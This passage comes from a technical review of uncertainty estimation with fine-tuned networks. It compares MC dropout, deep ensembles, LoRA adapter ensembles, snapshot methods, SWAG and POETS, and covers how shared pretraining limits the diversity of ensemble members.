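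*Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior* (2018) replies that a fixed rate is natural if dropout noise is part of the prior, which the data aren't supposed to change. Another option is to learn the rate during training. How much a fixed rate matters in practice depends on how the estimates are used. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) found that dropout's mutual information estimates fell within a fairly narrow range. Such estimates may be good enough for ranking inputs but are less suitable when their size matters.

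The better explanation for why ensembles disagree more is that dropout's masked networks share their trained weights. The duplication argument shows that dropout is a poor substitute for a posterior, but it doesn't explain this difference, because an ensemble trained on the duplicated dataset for half as many epochs would also come out almost unchanged.

With LoRA, dropout usually has even less to act on, because it applies only to the adapter's input:

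h = W₀x + αBA(m ⊙ x)

Here x is the layer's input, h its output, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The mask m contains 0 for each dropped entry and 1/(1 − p) for each kept one, where p is the dropout rate. The frozen part, W₀x, is the same in every pass unless an earlier layer's adapter has changed x.

How much dropout changes the correction depends on how the inputs combine. In LLaMA-13b, each row of A takes a weighted sum of 5,120 inputs. If all contribute equally with the same sign, 10% dropout typically changes the sum by about 0.5%. If the contributions mostly cancel, as they do when A is random, the typical change is about a third. Two adapters with different seeds differ more than that from the start, because their A matrices are unrelated.

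### Training runs seen through their predictions

The best-known evidence that separate training runs find different solutions comes from *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019). The paper mainly uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, on which its three networks reached 64%, 71% and 90% accuracy. It repeats some of the tests on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and on ImageNet, which has about a million training images in 1,000 classes.

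They compared networks by the cosine similarity of their weights, which is 1 for weights that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, and by the share of test images on which the networks chose different classes. Copies of a network saved at different points in one training run were largely similar on both measures. Networks from different random starts had a cosine similarity near zero, and their predictions differed much more. Three training runs formed separate paths on a two-dimensional map that places similar predictions close together.

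Next, they generated variants of a trained network by four methods. One applied dropout at various rates, another moved the weights in random directions, and two drew new weights from normal distributions fitted to the weights from the last stretch of training. Some variants had weights far from the original's, but on the map of predictions they all stayed close to the run they came from.

Disagreement alone is easy to produce, since a network that guesses at random disagrees with everything. Fort and colleagues therefore plotted each variant's accuracy against its diversity, defined as

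diversity = d / (1 − a)

where a is the variant's accuracy and d is the share of images on which it differs from the original network. They also worked out two limits for comparison. Suppose the original is 90% accurate on ten classes. If we flip its answers at random until accuracy falls to 85%, the result differs from the original on 5.6% of images, a diversity of 0.38. A second network that is also 90% accurate, but whose errors are unrelated to the original's, differs on 18.9% of images, a diversity of 1.89. The first gains its diversity by making more mistakes, while the second loses no accuracy.

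Separately trained networks had a better combination of accuracy and diversity than variants from any of the four methods, though they fell short of the upper limit. The gap was wider for harder datasets and more powerful networks.

The gap also widened on unfamiliar images. Fort and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. They measured disagreement among five samples by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is mutual information up to a constant factor. The divergence was 0.384 for separate runs, 0.155 for random directions, 0.153 for copies saved during one run, and 0.087 and 0.034 for the two normal distributions. These figures don't cover dropout.

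The two kinds of diversity can add up. An ensemble that also averaged over variants of each member did better than the plain ensemble, although most of the gain came from the separate runs.

All these networks were trained from scratch, and most are tiny by current standards. Their diversity came more from random initial weights than from the order of the data. Fort and colleagues also tried a sampler designed to move between solutions within one run. Its samples were less diverse than separately initialized networks, apparently because the samples shared a starting point. Adapters also share a starting point, the pretrained model, so the 2019 effect may not be the same size for them.

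### Could the solutions be the same network with its units reordered?

The order of units within a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the function the network computes. The smallest network in the 2019 experiments has 16 channels in its first layer, which can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways. Two training runs could therefore learn similar features but store them in different places, so their weights would look unrelated.

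Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that most separately trained solutions would lie in a single basin after a suitable reordering. In 2022, Ainsworth and colleagues developed methods to find such reorderings, which for some networks removed the rise in loss along the straight line between two solutions.

This weakens the evidence from weights. A cosine similarity near zero is weak evidence that two networks differ if a network can have almost no similarity to a reordered copy of itself. It also weakens the common picture in which members disagree because they lie in separate basins. The evidence from predictions is unaffected, since reordering doesn't change predictions and so can't create disagreement. Fort and colleagues allowed for reordering by counting two solutions as different only if they compute different functions. Separate runs still give different answers, possibly even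 when their solutions lie in one basin after reordering.

Adapters have a similar ambiguity. The frozen units keep their order, but for any invertible r-by-r matrix R, replacing B with BR and A with R⁻¹A leaves the product BA unchanged. Two adapters with very different A and B matrices can therefore make the same correction, so for adapters too, comparing predictions is safer than comparing weights.

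### Dropout compared with adapter ensembles

Wang and colleagues compared dropout with separately trained adapters on LLaMA-13b, using five passes for each, so both took about the same compute to run. Dropout, applied to the adapter's input, was only marginally better than a single model. The five separately trained adapters gave much larger gains in accuracy and calibration.

Mühlematter and colleagues report a similar ranking for image classifiers, but with some evidence in dropout's favour. On CIFAR-100, with 16 members in each ensemble, they found:

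| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fully fine-tuned network | 76.6% | 0.145 | 1.181 |
| MC dropout | 77.1% | 0.055 | 1.138 |
| Full fine-tuning ensemble | 79.8% | 0.100 | 0.745 |
| Single adapter | 79.6% | 0.014 | 0.671 |
| Adapter ensemble | 82.5% | 0.035 | 0.587 |

The adapter ensemble beats dropout on every measure, but dropout appears to have run on the fully fine-tuned network rather than on an adapter. A single adapter without any averaging also beats dropout on every measure, so much of the ensemble's advantage comes from using adapters rather than from averaging them.

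The top three rows make a fairer comparison. Dropout has a lower ECE than the full fine-tuning ensemble (0.055 against 0.100) and needs one training run instead of 16. But it lowers the single network's NLL by only 0.043, while the ensemble lowers it by 0.436. Dropout brought average confidence closer to accuracy but did little to raise the probabilities of the right answers.

Results on two other datasets are more favourable to dropout. On photographs of skin lesions, dropout cut the single network's NLL from 1.138 to 0.631, and its ECE of 0.099 was slightly below the full fine-tuning ensemble's 0.105. On iNaturalist, which contains photographs of 5,089 species, dropout raised accuracy from 42.6% to 47.5%, but the four-member full fine-tuning ensemble did better than dropout on accuracy (49.6%), ECE (0.199 against 0.206) and NLL (0.716 against 0.895). The adapter ensemble had the lowest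 ECE and NLL on both datasets.

Dropout did worst at telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Mühlematter and colleagues used the confidence of CIFAR-100 classifiers to separate CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images, and measured the separation by AUROC, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Dropout scored 56.6, below the single network's 75.6 and the adapter ensemble's 82.1. Its score varied by about 10 points between training runs, compared with 0.3 or less for the other two, so the result may partly reflect an unstable setup.

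The newest comparison of the two methods comes from *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, a benchmark that Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues published in June 2026. They tested Qwen3 language models and their image-reading versions, comparing ten passes through one adapter with 10% dropout against an ensemble of ten adapters.

On ARC-Challenge, the set of harder school science questions, dropout barely changed ECE. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, dropout lowered ECE from 0.363 to 0.348, while the ensemble lowered it to 0.245. For the four larger models, dropout left ECE unchanged to three decimal places, while the ensemble lowered it by between 0.008 and 0.053.

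The NLL results depend on training set size. In Winogrande, the model chooses which of two words fits a gap in a sentence. MathVerse contains math problems with diagrams, and in SymbolicRegressionQA the model identifies which formula produced a plotted curve.

| Task and model size | Training examples | Single adapter | MC dropout | Ten adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande small, 8 billion | 640 | 2.614 | 2.373 | 1.803 |
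| ARC-Challenge, 8 billion | 1,119 | 0.833 | 0.839 | 0.640 |
| MathVerse, 8 billion | 1,465 | 4.757 | 4.265 | 1.849 |
| SymbolicRegressionQA, 8 billion | 10,000 | 0.092 | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| Winogrande large, 14 billion | 10,234 | 0.308 | 0.305 | 0.327 |

The ensemble does clearly better on the three small training sets. Dropout's gains on Winogrande small and MathVerse are no larger than the variation between training runs. On the two large sets, dropout has better NLL and accuracy than the ensemble (96.1% vs. 95.2% accuracy on SymbolicRegressionQA and 88.4% vs. 86.7% on Winogrande). Dropout was also better on both measures with the two smaller models tested on SymbolicRegressionQA.

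Training length explains part of this pattern. Each adapter trained for 5,000 steps with a batch size of four, or 20,000 examples, which is about 31 passes over the smallest dataset in the table but only two over the largest. An adapter is much less overconfident after two passes than after 31, so there is less overconfidence for averaging to correct.

It doesn't explain why the ensemble did worse than a single adapter, though. Samplawski and colleagues averaged the members' probabilities, and the NLL of such a pool can't exceed the average NLL of its members. On SymbolicRegressionQA, the ten members must therefore have had an average NLL of at least 0.132, compared with 0.092 for the single adapters. The benchmark describes the members as ordinary adapters trained in parallel, but they evidently fitted the task less well than adapters trained alone. Dropout did better on the large sets because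 the ensemble's members were weaker, so those results don't show that masks are more useful than separate training runs. The same difference could also have inflated the ensemble's lead on the small sets, because members that trained less effectively would have overfitted less.

Dropout did better in a test of active learning, in which the model helps choose its own training examples. Samplawski and colleagues started with ten labelled examples from SymbolicRegressionQA and repeatedly added the ten candidates with the highest mutual information. Dropout reached a lower NLL than a single adapter that chose examples by entropy, and performed about as well as BLoB, which learns a probability distribution over adapter weights. The ensemble was among the stronger methods. Choosing examples requires only a ranking, so dropout's disagreement can be useful even if it is too small overall. Part of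 dropout's advantage over the single adapter may have come from averaging ten predictions at test time.

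## How much disagreement is left when all members share one pretrained model?

The networks that Fort and colleagues compared in 2019 started from different random weights, so they computed different functions even before training. In an adapter ensemble, each member's B matrix starts at zero, so every member initially gives the same answers as the pretrained model, including its wrong ones, and all later disagreement has to come from fine-tuning. Image classifiers are a partial exception because a task with new classes needs a new last layer, which each member usually starts from its own random weights.

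### What an adapter's seed changes

Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the adapted matrix W. Full fine-tuning with a step size of η would change W by −ηG. For an adapter, the chain rule gives

gradient for A = αBᵀG

gradient for B = αGAᵀ

Because B starts at zero, the first step leaves A unchanged and moves B to −ηαGAᵀ, which makes the correction

αBA = −ηα²GAᵀA

The factor AᵀA removes every part of the input that lies outside the r directions given by the rows of A. If two members train on the same first batch, they have the same G, and their corrections differ only in which directions AᵀA keeps. Wang and colleagues train with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each entry of the gradient, but the correction is still B times the original A, so it still uses only the part of the input along those r directions.

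The adapters of two members have almost no directions in common. In LLaMA-13b, a rank-8 adapter uses 8 of 5,120 directions. When a vector in one member's eight-dimensional space is projected onto another member's space, it keeps on average 8/5,120 of its squared length, or 0.16%.

Later steps also change A, but the effect of the seed can last. Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024), in *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large with five seeds to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The five A matrices stayed dissimilar, while the five B matrices ended up similar. When adapters for four tasks started from the same A, their A matrices stayed similar and their B matrices differed. In these runs, the seed determined which features of the input an adapter used, and the task determined how it turned them into an output. The similarity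 of the B matrices across seeds is consistent with the formula for the first step, because every column of GAᵀ is a linear combination of the columns of G, whatever A is.

Nearly orthogonal corrections can still have similar effects. G is a sum over training examples of δᵢxᵢᵀ, where xᵢ is the layer's input for example i and δᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. With plain gradient descent, the first step therefore changes the output for a new input x by

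−ηα² Σᵢ δᵢ (Axᵢ · Ax)

Full fine-tuning would change it by −η Σᵢ δᵢ (xᵢ · x). The adapter replaces the dot product xᵢ · x, a measure of the inputs' similarity, with an estimate from r random directions. The estimate is right on average, apart from a constant factor, so the members' changes have a common part and a random part. At rank 8 and for a single training example, the standard deviation of the random part is about half the common part if x points in the same direction as xᵢ, but 3.6 times the common part if their cosine similarity is 0.1. After one step, members therefore respond fairly alike to inputs that resemble a training example and differ much more, in relative terms, on inputs that don't. Real training takes thousands of steps and adapts dozens of matrices, so some of the randomness may average out.

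Zhu and colleagues describe a case in which members agree exactly. If a layer's inputs span at most r directions, where r is the adapter's rank, almost any random A can give the same function as a trained one, provided B matches it. Suppose the rank is 1 and every training input has two equal entries, (c, c). One member has A = (1, 0) and another has A = (0, 1). These vectors are orthogonal, but both extract c from every training input, so with the same B the members make identical predictions on those inputs. They differ only on inputs with unequal entries, such as (1, 0), from which the first extracts 1 and the second 0.

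### Initial weights and data order

To separate the effects of initial weights and data order, Wang and colleagues trained adapters on CommonsenseQA under three settings: different initial weights with the same data order, different data orders with the same initial weights, and both held fixed. Varying either one alone made the ensemble better than its average member. Data order contributed more, most clearly in runs with regularisation. Wang and colleagues caution that the two contributions are hard to separate exactly and recommend varying both.

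For networks trained from scratch, the ranking is reversed. Fort and colleagues found that initial weights mattered more than data order, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that varying data order on top of initial weights increased the spread of small language models by only about 4%. The difference makes sense because random initial weights give a new network a function of its own, whereas an adapter's initial weights affect only how it responds to later gradients. Data order changes the gradients themselves. With 8,741 questions in batches of 32, a run of 20 epochs takes about 5,500 steps, and each member trains on a different random batch at each step.

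Adapters that share one pretrained model may disagree little compared with adapters built on different models. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) trained 261 adapted models to predict brain activity, using various pretrained models, output layers and training settings. Changing the seed, rank, adapted layers or training subset produced little diversity, and changing the architecture produced more. But the more diverse models also tended to be weaker individually, so not all of their disagreement was useful.

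### Do members that share a pretrained model stay in one basin?

The clearest measurement of what an ensemble loses by sharing a pretrained model comes from full fine-tuning. *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin* (Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev et al., 2023) compares two kinds of ensemble, both built from ResNet-50 image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet in five independent runs. One kind has five networks fine-tuned from a single pretrained model, and the other has one network fine-tuned from each of the five. The paper makes this comparison for supervised pretraining, which uses image labels, and for self-supervised pretraining, which doesn't.

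| Pretraining | Task | One pretrained model | Five pretrained models | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | CIFAR-10 | 97.52% | 97.69% | 0.17 |
| Supervised | CIFAR-100 | 85.65% | 86.82% | 1.17 |
| Supervised | SUN-397 | 62.23% | 64.65% | 2.42 |
| Self-supervised | CIFAR-10 | 97.97% | 98.14% | 0.17 |
| Self-supervised | CIFAR-100 | 87.33% | 88.10% | 0.77 |
| Self-supervised | SUN-397 | 65.77% | 67.04% | 1.27 |

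The accuracy gaps vary a lot in points, but they all lie between 4% and 8% of the shared-model ensemble's errors. Sharing one pretrained model therefore lowers accuracy consistently but modestly. The comparison doesn't cover calibration.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues also averaged the weights of two networks in varying proportions and measured the accuracy of each average. Accuracy did not drop significantly when both networks were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, so the two lay in the same basin. Cyclical learning rates could push networks out of that basin, but the networks then lost the benefits of pretraining.

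Fine-tuning the same pretrained model does not always lead to the same low-loss region. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied BERT models fine-tuned on the same task with different seeds, which set the data order and the initial weights of the last layer. On each of three tasks, the models fell into clusters. Loss stayed low along the straight line between the weights of two models in the same cluster, but rose along the line between models in different clusters.

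Models in different clusters behaved differently. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. "The cat was scared by the dog" follows from "The dog scared the cat", but "The dog was scared by the cat" doesn't, although it has the same main words. Models in one cluster tended to accept any sentence with matching words, while those in the other took more account of syntax. Models like these often score about the same on ordinary test questions but differ on questions built to expose the shortcut. An ensemble with members from both clusters could therefore disagree on those questions, even though all its members began as the same BERT model. But a small ensemble might draw all its members from one cluster.

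For adapters, the evidence on basins is harder to interpret. Dold, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference*, trained separate adapters on Qwen2.5-7B and found that training loss rose about midway along the straight line between them. But they interpolated A and B separately, and multiplying the averaged matrices doesn't give the average of the adapters' corrections. Suppose one adapter has matrices A and B and another has −A and −B. Both make the same correction, so their predictions are identical, but halfway between them both matrices are zero, so the loss is that of the pretrained model. A rise in loss along such a line is therefore weak evidence that two adapters are different solutions. The tests by Sadrtdinov and colleagues and by Juneja and colleagues don't have this problem, because they interpolated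 full weights.

### How spread falls as members share more training

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the loss of diversity in predictions rather than weights. They trained small language models that predict text one byte at a time, with 0.8 million to 170 million parameters, on web pages selected for educational content. Each model saw 200 bytes of text per parameter. At several points in training they branched off a copy, which kept the original's weights and optimiser state and saw the same remaining text in a different order. They divided the geometric spread of the original and its branch by the spread of two models with different initial weights and data orders throughout. If R is this retained share, the share lost follows

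1 − R ≈ 0.857 (b/T)^0.445

where b is the amount of training before the branch and T is the total. The exponent is close to one half, so the loss of spread grows roughly with the square root of the shared fraction. Sharing the first tenth of training loses about 31% of the spread, and sharing half loses about 63%. Doubling the shared fraction multiplies the loss by about 1.36, so the earliest shared training costs the most diversity per step.

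They then tested adapters on the five larger models. They froze each model after 62.5% of its training and trained pairs of adapters, with ranks from 8 to half the model's width, on the remaining text. The adapters covered all the attention and feed-forward matrices.

| How the pair trained | Share of independent spread retained |
|---|---|
| Branched after 0.5% of training | 90–104% |
| Branched after 2.5% | 83–97% |
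| Branched after 12.5% | 66–72% |
| Branched after 62.5%, all weights trained | 25–38% |
| Branched after 62.5%, only adapters trained | 9–18% |

The ranges cover models of different sizes and, in the last row, different ranks. For models with about 2.7 million parameters, pooling two independent runs lowered the loss by 0.030 bits per byte, while pooling a model and its late branch lowered it by 0.007. The average member's loss was 1.542 bits per byte in both cases. Members that shared most of their training were no worse on average, but they made more of the same errors.

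Even after pooling, every adapter pair also had a higher loss than a single branch with all its weights trained, by 0.010 to 0.044 bits per byte. The adapters' low disagreement therefore did not mean that they had little left to learn. A user who took it as a sign of confidence would have trusted them more than even the better, fully trained model deserved.

Higher rank lowered the loss of individual adapters at every model size, but its effect on spread was mixed. Going from rank 8 to half the model's width reduced the retained share from 11% to 9% in the smallest of the five models and raised it from 10% to 18% in the largest. The increase in the largest model agrees with *POETS* (2026), which trained ensembles of last-layer adapters by reinforcement learning and found that diversity rose consistently between rank 16 and rank 256.

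These measurements come from one original model per size and one adapter pair per rank and size. The adapters started with a new optimiser state and their own learning rate, so the comparison with full branches doesn't isolate the effect of low rank. The largest model is about 1/76 the size of LLaMA-13b. Among the five models, the proportion of disagreement that full branches retained rose from 25% in the smallest to 38% in the largest, so sharing a pretrained model may remove less disagreement when models have billions of parameters.

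The larger difference from normal practice is the task. These adapters continued pretraining on the same kind of text, in a single pass, whereas ordinary fine-tuning teaches a new task, often with many passes over a few thousand examples. If we treated fine-tuning as the last stage of one long training run, b/T would be very close to one, and the formula would predict a loss of about 86%. The formula can't be right when b/T is that close to one, because members that share all their training must lose 100%. The law is good evidence that a shared history removes diversity, but it does not give a figure for five adapters trained on a new task.

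### Image classifiers with more diverse adapters

Mühlematter and colleagues found the opposite when they compared 16 adapters with 16 fully fine-tuned networks on HAM10000, a set of skin lesion photographs. All 32 started from one image classifier pretrained on ImageNet. The adapters chose different classes from one another more often than the fully fine-tuned networks did. Their overall output distributions, which combine each member's predictions across the test set, also differed more.

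The weights showed the same ranking. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength. In the fully fine-tuned networks, the strongest directions stayed close to those of the pretrained model, so they were similar across members. The rank-4 adapters introduced strong new directions that were nearly orthogonal to the pretrained ones and to those of other members. The strengths had a similar pattern in every adapter.

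The weight results are weak evidence of diversity. Random A matrices are nearly orthogonal from the start, so the new directions could differ even between members that make the same predictions, as in the rank-1 example. The disagreement rate is better evidence because it compares the predictions themselves. The fully fine-tuned members had little to make them differ, since only the last layer started from different weights. Mühlematter and colleagues also tried adding noise to the pretrained weights, but this did not improve the results.

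Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that the members of this baseline share a pretrained model, whereas their reference uses independently trained models. That difference explains only part of the conflict, because the two groups also disagree on a more similar comparison. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared adapters with full-parameter branches from the same frozen point, the adapters had two to four times less spread. Mühlematter and colleagues made the same kind of comparison and found more diversity in the adapters.

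### What could explain the conflict?

One possibility is that the two papers measure different things. Published Brier scores allow a check with a single measure. When an ensemble averages probabilities, the average member's Brier score minus the ensemble's score equals the variance of the members' predictions around their mean, whatever the right answers are. If the single networks in Mühlematter and colleagues' experiments are typical of ensemble members, their scores imply these variances:

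| Task | Fully fine-tuned members | Adapter members |
|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 0.073 | 0.081 |
| ESC-50 (environmental sounds) | 0.031 | 0.048 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.024 | 0.034 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 0.086 | 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.033 | 0.018 |
| iNaturalist (species) | 0.042 | 0.006 |

Adapters vary more on three tasks and less on the other three. The difference on HAM10000 is within the variation between runs, but two smaller pretrained models differ in the same direction on that task (0.060 against 0.073 and 0.061 against 0.090). Adapters are therefore not consistently more diverse, even within this one set of experiments.

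Overconfidence affects the variance but not the disagreement rate. When two members choose different classes, their probabilities are far apart if both are 99% confident and close together if both are 55% confident. On CIFAR-100, a single fully fine-tuned network is far more overconfident than a single adapter, which probably explains part of the larger variance among fully fine-tuned networks. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use spread, which also depends on the probabilities, so counting how often the top answers differ could rank their models differently.

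The task also matters. Skin lesions and sounds are unlike the ImageNet photographs used in pretraining, so an adapter has to change the model a lot, and there may be many ways to do so. CIFAR photographs are closer to ImageNet. Continued pretraining on the same kind of text, as in Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' tests, requires the least change. These differences would explain the order of the results, except that film reviews aren't obviously far from BERT's training text.

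The full fine-tuning baselines also differ. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained their branches for another 37.5% of the pretraining run, at learning rates matched to the original's, while Mühlematter and colleagues' networks stayed near their pretrained weights. Full fine-tuning therefore had far more opportunity to produce different models in the first study, which would make adapters look worse by comparison there even if they behaved identically in both.

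The two groups also set up their adapters very differently. For their image classifier on HAM10000, Mühlematter and colleagues drew the entries of A with a standard deviation of roughly 0.51, about ten times the usual scale, and used a learning rate of 0.0001. For a language model of the same width, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' entries had a standard deviation of 0.036, and their learning rate was 0.003. Both groups used versions of Adam, which typically moves each weight by at most about the learning rate per step. At that maximum rate, a typical entry of A could move by its initial size in about 12 steps in the language models, but would need about 5,000 steps in the image classifier. The language models' adapters could therefore replace their random directions with learned ones early in training, and two members with the same data would tend to learn similar directions. Such convergence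 can happen, since the adapters of Riaz and colleagues came to respond to the same directions within two or three passes through the data. The image classifier's adapters probably kept most of their random directions.

Mühlematter and colleagues varied the initial scale of A in ensembles of eight adapters on HAM10000. They scored diversity as one minus the average correlation between the members' value matrices. At the usual scale the score was only 0.006, so the matrices were almost the same. At 12 times that scale the score was 0.184, accuracy rose from 85.4% to 88.1%, and NLL fell from 0.405 to 0.345. Some of this improvement may come from better individual members, because a larger A also makes the correction grow faster. At 40 times the usual scale the diversity score reached 0.511, but accuracy and NLL barely changed from their values at 12 times.

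## Can training be changed to give more useful disagreement?

Several training choices affect how much members disagree, including the initial scale of A, each member's starting point, the examples it sees and its loss function. Many changes to these choices also make the individual members worse, so an ensemble whose members disagree more can predict less well.

### Members from a single training run

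The cheapest way to get several members is to collect them all from one run. Snapshot ensembling, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2017, does this by repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate. In a cycle of T steps, the rate at step t is

η(t) = (η_max / 2) × [1 + cos(πt/T)]

In each cycle, the learning rate starts at η_max, which moves the network away from its current solution, and falls smoothly to zero, which lets the network settle into another. The user saves a copy at the end of each cycle and averages the copies' predictions. This saves training time, but the ensemble still needs one pass per member for each question.

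Sadrtdinov and colleagues tried snapshots on the pretrained image classifiers from their basin experiments. They fine-tuned the first network normally and then ran further cycles of various lengths and maximum learning rates. Low rates gave nearly identical snapshots. Higher rates gave more varied ones, but test accuracy fell with each cycle while training accuracy rose or stayed at its maximum. Each cycle took the network further from the pretrained weights and increased its overfitting to the new task.

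The paper's own method, StarSSE, prevents this drift by starting every later member from the first fine-tuned network instead of from the previous snapshot. Only that first network is trained from the pretrained weights, at a normal learning rate. The later members explore around its solution, usually at a higher rate. In the best settings for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SUN-397, that rate was between 2 and 32 times the normal one.

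The CIFAR-100 results with self-supervised pretraining show the trade-off. Diversity here is the rate at which two members disagree, divided by the higher of their error rates and multiplied by 100, which is close to Fort and colleagues' definition.

| How the five members were made | Average member | Diversity | Ensemble | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fine-tuning, one pretrained model | 85.96% | 66 | 87.33% | 1.37 |
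| Separate fine-tuning, five pretrained models | 85.96% | 80 | 88.10% | 2.14 |
| Snapshots, low rate | 85.87% | 47 | 86.57% | 0.70 |
| Snapshots, best rate | 85.27% | 72 | 87.11% | 1.84 |
| Snapshots, high rate | 82.52% | 81 | 85.60% | 3.08 |
| StarSSE, best rate | 85.79% | 72 | 87.63% | 1.84 |
| StarSSE, high rate | 83.65% | 82 | 86.20% | 2.55 |

The high-rate snapshots are as diverse as networks with separate pretraining and gain the most from averaging, but they still form the worst ensemble in the table because their individual members are 3.4 points less accurate. At its best rate, StarSSE gets most of its extra diversity while losing only 0.17 points of accuracy per member.

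StarSSE beat separate fine-tuning from one pretrained model in five of six comparisons, by 0.09 to 1.97 points, but never matched fine-tuning from five pretrained models. The comparison with separate fine-tuning somewhat favours StarSSE, because Sadrtdinov and colleagues chose StarSSE's settings for ensemble accuracy but chose the settings for separate fine-tuning for the accuracy of a single network. StarSSE did worse than separate fine-tuning on artificially corrupted CIFAR-100 images, where its members were still more diverse (67 against 63) but less accurate (57.9% against 58.5%). A method chosen for its results on familiar images may therefore be a poor choice for unfamiliar ones, where uncertainty estimates matter most.

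### Snapshots of adapters

*ST-LoRA* (Farag, Hoxha and colleagues, 2026) applied snapshots to adapters. The task was to assign a class to every pixel (segmentation) in greenhouse photographs of sweet peppers and drone photographs of cauliflowers. The adapters train in one run with a cyclical learning rate, and the copies saved during the run form an ensemble of four or five members. For one of the networks, Mask2Former, a saved adapter takes up 5.5 MB, compared with 432 MB for a full copy of the network.

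The main baseline is a snapshot ensemble with all weights trained. The table gives averages over five seeds. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) is the overlap between the predicted and true regions of a class, divided by their combined area and averaged over classes.

| Network | mIoU, adapters | mIoU, all weights | ECE, adapters | ECE, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Former | 67.3% | 68.8% | 0.0033 | 0.0032 |
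| SegFormer-B2 | 67.8% | 67.2% | 0.0030 | 0.0044 |
| EoMT | 67.5% | 68.7% | 0.0032 | 0.0033 |

Adapters did significantly better on both measures with SegFormer and significantly worse on mIoU with EoMT. The other differences were within the variation between seeds.

A second experiment on the pepper images compared more methods, all with Mask2Former. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) needs only one pass because it estimates uncertainty from how far an input's internal features are from those of the training data.

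| Method | mIoU | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 66.9% | 0.0192 | 0.0476 |
| Single model, temperature scaling | 66.9% | 0.0193 | 0.0467 |
| MC dropout | 65.1% | 0.0193 | 0.0440 |
| DDU | 65.5% | 0.0197 | 0.0419 |
| Snapshots, all weights | 69.9% | 0.0171 | 0.0389 |
| Snapshots, adapters | 69.2% | 0.0186 | 0.0518 |

The adapter snapshots segment almost as well as the full ones, but their NLL is the worst in the table, worse even than a single uncorrected model's. Their Brier score is better than the single model's. Since a few very confident errors can dominate NLL, the most likely explanation is that the snapshots share some confident mistakes that averaging can't remove. The ECE results are inconclusive because the paper gives two values for the adapter snapshots. In the comparison of methods it is 0.0026, better than the full snapshots' 0.0068. In the significance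 tests, which repeat the same Brier score and NLL, it is 0.0187, significantly worse.

Farag and colleagues attribute the limited effect of averaging to a lack of diversity, because the members share their initial weights and differ only through the learning rate schedule. The benchmark doesn't include an ensemble of separately trained adapters, so it doesn't show how much disagreement is lost by taking all the members from a single run.

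### Sampling around one solution

Another way to get members from one run is to fit a distribution to its weights and draw each member from it. SWAG (2019) continues training at a constant learning rate and saves the weights at intervals. It then fits a normal distribution with the average of the saved weights as its mean and a covariance based on how they varied.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues fitted SWAG to 20 saved copies of a fine-tuned classifier. On CIFAR-100, an ensemble of five models drawn from the resulting distribution reached 86.99% accuracy, compared with 87.33% for separate fine-tuning, and its diversity was 37, compared with 66. On SUN-397, a set of scene photographs, SWAG matched separate fine-tuning (65.83% against 65.77%) but not StarSSE (66.37%). The narrowest of the seven distribution widths tried on CIFAR-100 worked best, so SWAG's accuracy there probably came more from the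 averaged weights than from disagreement between the drawn models.

Onal, Flöge and colleagues (2024) applied SWAG to LoRA adapters on language models and found it competitive with more complicated Bayesian methods. The distribution covers only the adapter weights, so it takes little memory. Averaging A and B separately is also less of a problem than for adapters from different runs, because the two matrices change gradually within one run and are unlikely to flip sign between saved copies. But the sampled adapters share a fine-tuning run as well as a pretrained model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues say their branching law predicts a loss of diversity in both LoRA ensembles and methods that use the end of one training run.

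### Different data for each member

*POETS* trains each ensemble member on different data. It uses reinforcement learning to train language models that propose proteins, molecules and quantum circuits. The members are up to 16 adapters on the output layer of one network. They share the rest of the network, which is also trained, unlike in an ordinary adapter ensemble. Because the shared part runs only once, 16 members add just 7.7% to the running time and 16.8% to peak memory.

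For every generated answer, each adapter in the ensemble draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean 1 and multiplies the answer's effect on its training by this weight. The weight is 0 or 1 with a probability of 37% each, 2 with 18% and higher with 8%. This imitates drawing a training set with replacement, but it also works when new data keep arriving. When the experimenters moved all these weights towards 1, so that the adapters learned more equally from every answer, the adapters became less diverse.

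Lakshminarayanan and colleagues rejected resampling because each member misses 37% of the examples. Resampling does less harm here, because the shared part of the network learns from an answer unless every member misses it, which happens for about one answer in nine million with 16 members. In an ordinary adapter ensemble, the members share no trainable weights, so each would learn nothing from the examples it misses.

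To check whether disagreement tracked error, *POETS* uses the fact that a model trained with a penalty for leaving its starting point implies a reward for each answer. If π is the trained model, π_ref the starting model and β the strength of the penalty, the implied reward is

r(y) = β [log π(y) − log π_ref(y)] + constant

On three drug design tasks, the variance of the members' implied rewards had a correlation of 0.47 to 0.50 with the squared error of their average. Even perfect uncertainty estimates would not reach 1. If v is the correct variance and the error is normally distributed, the squared error is v times the square of a standard normal variable, and its correlation with v is

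SD(v) / √(3 Var(v) + 2 E[v]²)

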